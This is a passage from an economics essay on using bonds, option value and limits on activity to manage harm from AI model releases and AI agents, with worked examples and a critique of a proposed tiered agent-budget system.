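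- In a 1986 federal survey, 39 percent of the sampled sites on that land had not been restored.
- A non-governmental study put the number of abandoned mines nationwide at 557,000 and the cost of cleaning them up at $32 billion to $72 billion.

These figures probably include many mines that never had a bond, so they are better evidence of what happens without collateral than of how well collateral works. Boyd concludes that assurance rules had significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery. He also finds that some programmes required too little money and others accepted unreliable security.

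Most programmes let a wealthy company comply by showing that it has enough assets and a good credit rating. The leading AI developers could probably pass such a test without setting any money aside. But environmental damage often appears years or decades later, by which time a company may have gone bankrupt or sold its assets and dissolved. Boyd notes that environmental claims generally have no special priority over other debts in bankruptcy. Money already in escrow therefore protects victims much better than a company's current financial strength does.

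Mines are also a fairly easy case, because the pit stays in place and an engineer can estimate the cost of filling it. If regulators have often required too little collateral for mines, they are unlikely to set it more accurately for a new AI model.

### The value of waiting

An action may be worth postponing when nobody can prove that it is safe. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this choice for natural environments. Clearing a forest is irreversible, but an owner who leaves it standing can still clear it later and may by then have learned how valuable it is. A calculation based only on average costs and benefits today omits the value of being able to make that later choice.

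The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, because nobody can withdraw them after others have downloaded them. Suppose publication brings benefits of $40 million this year and $160 million afterwards. Suppose also that the model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous ability, which would cause $1.5 billion of harm regardless of when the developer published the weights. A year of testing would show whether the model has this ability.

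| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $200 million | −$1,300 million | $50 million |
| Wait a year, then publish without testing | $160 million | −$1,340 million | $10 million |
| Wait a year, test, and publish only if safe | $160 million | $0 | $144 million |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Publishing now passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its expected value is positive, at $50 million, but waiting for the test is worth $94 million more. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this kind of gain doesn't depend on risk aversion. The table uses only averages.

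Economists have measured the gain in two ways. One is to count what the test adds if the delay happens anyway, which here is $134 million. The other is to subtract the $40 million lost by waiting, which leaves $94 million, and only this net figure shows whether to wait. Fisher treated the two approaches as formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting.

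*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, stresses that waiting helps only if the uncertainty can be resolved in the meantime. In the example, a test that missed some dangerous models would still have to catch at least 30 percent of them to justify the year's delay. Existing tests might do that for a specific ability, such as writing malware, but no test comes close to doing it for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

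Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science allows further warming. The value of waiting also varies. A study of forests in Costa Rica, described in the chapter, found that it mattered less than the price researchers put on the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

If the developer kept all the benefits and bore none of the harm, it would earn $200 million by publishing now and $144 million on average by testing first. A $60 million bond, forfeited for publishing before the test, would be enough to make it wait.

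### Fitting the activity to the stake

The usual method estimates the harm and then sets the stake. A regulator or client can also start with the stake and restrict the agent until the largest harm it could cause is no greater:

largest possible harm ≤ S

A deployer with a $10,000 stake could limit its purchasing agent to $500 per order and 20 unchecked orders at a time. Even if all 20 orders were worthless, the client would lose at most $10,000, which the stake covers.

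A spending limit also deals with heavy tails, because it caps the loss itself, while a policy limit caps only the insurer's share.

Baxi (2026) designed a system of this kind in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*. Three tests check whether an agent follows instructions when they are shortened, resists invented facts, and changes its behaviour when challenged on an ethical question. The agent's lowest result decides its tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling. The agent's exposure, the sum of the penalties in all its current contracts, can't exceed that ceiling.

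Baxi gives no dollar amounts, but suppose a score of 0.4 allows $1,000 of exposure, 0.6 allows $10,000 and 0.8 allows $100,000. An agent's lowest score sets its ceiling, so an agent that scores 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65 is limited to $10,000. Scores also decay, so that agents have to retake the tests. If they fell by about 10 percent a month, the 0.65 would drop below 0.6 in a little over three weeks, and the ceiling would fall to $1,000.

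Baxi proves that exposure never exceeds the ceiling, which is true almost by construction. The definition of exposure is weak because a contract with a $1,000 penalty counts as $1,000 even if a breach would cause $1 million of damage. The ceiling therefore limits harm only where the penalty is at least as large as the worst outcome. The design covers only tasks whose results a machine can check. It also doesn't specify whether anyone has to post money to back the ceiling, though Baxi suggests deposits of computing power or escrow.

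Another theorem states that the system's safety never declines as it grows, which is false. Baxi measures safety as the average robustness of all agents, weighted by exposure. If agents that score 0.8 join agents that score 0.9, and the two groups have the same total exposure, the average falls to 0.85. Total exposure also grows as agents are added. A thousand agents with ceilings of $10,000 each could lose $10 million together, and a common shock could make them all fail at once. The ceiling should therefore apply to all of a deployer's agents combined. Otherwise, the deployer could multiply its limit by adding agents.

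How well the rule works depends on what the agent can do.

| What the agent can do | What limits the harm | Does the harm fit a fixed stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from a client's account | The balance it can reach | Yes |
| Order goods | Order size and the number of unchecked orders | Usually, unless the goods can injure someone |
| Read customer records | The number of records it can open | Only roughly |
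| Release software or organisms that copy themselves | Nothing, after the release | No |

Payments suit the rule best because the limit and the harm are both in dollars, and a bank or a smart contract can refuse any transfer above the limit. However, the limit makes the agent less useful. To raise its total limit from $10,000 to $1 million, a deployer has to post another $990,000 in collateral, which at 5 percent costs $49,500 a year. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much business the deployer loses under the $10,000 limit.

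Matching a stake to the possible harm is harder when the harm comes from leaked information, because information is easy to copy. A deployer could let its agent open only 100 records and assume that each leaked record causes $100 of harm, so that a $10,000 stake would cover the total. But one of those records might contain the password to the whole database, and whoever receives a leaked file can pass it on for years after the deployer has recovered its stake.

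The rule fails completely for harm that spreads by itself. A malicious program that starts on one computer and doubles its reach every hour is on more than a million computers after 20 hours. Releasing it might cost a few cents, so neither a spending limit nor a limit of one release per agent would prevent the harm. Only a limit of zero releases keeps the harm within a stake, and an agent reliably stays within that limit only if it has no means of releasing the program.
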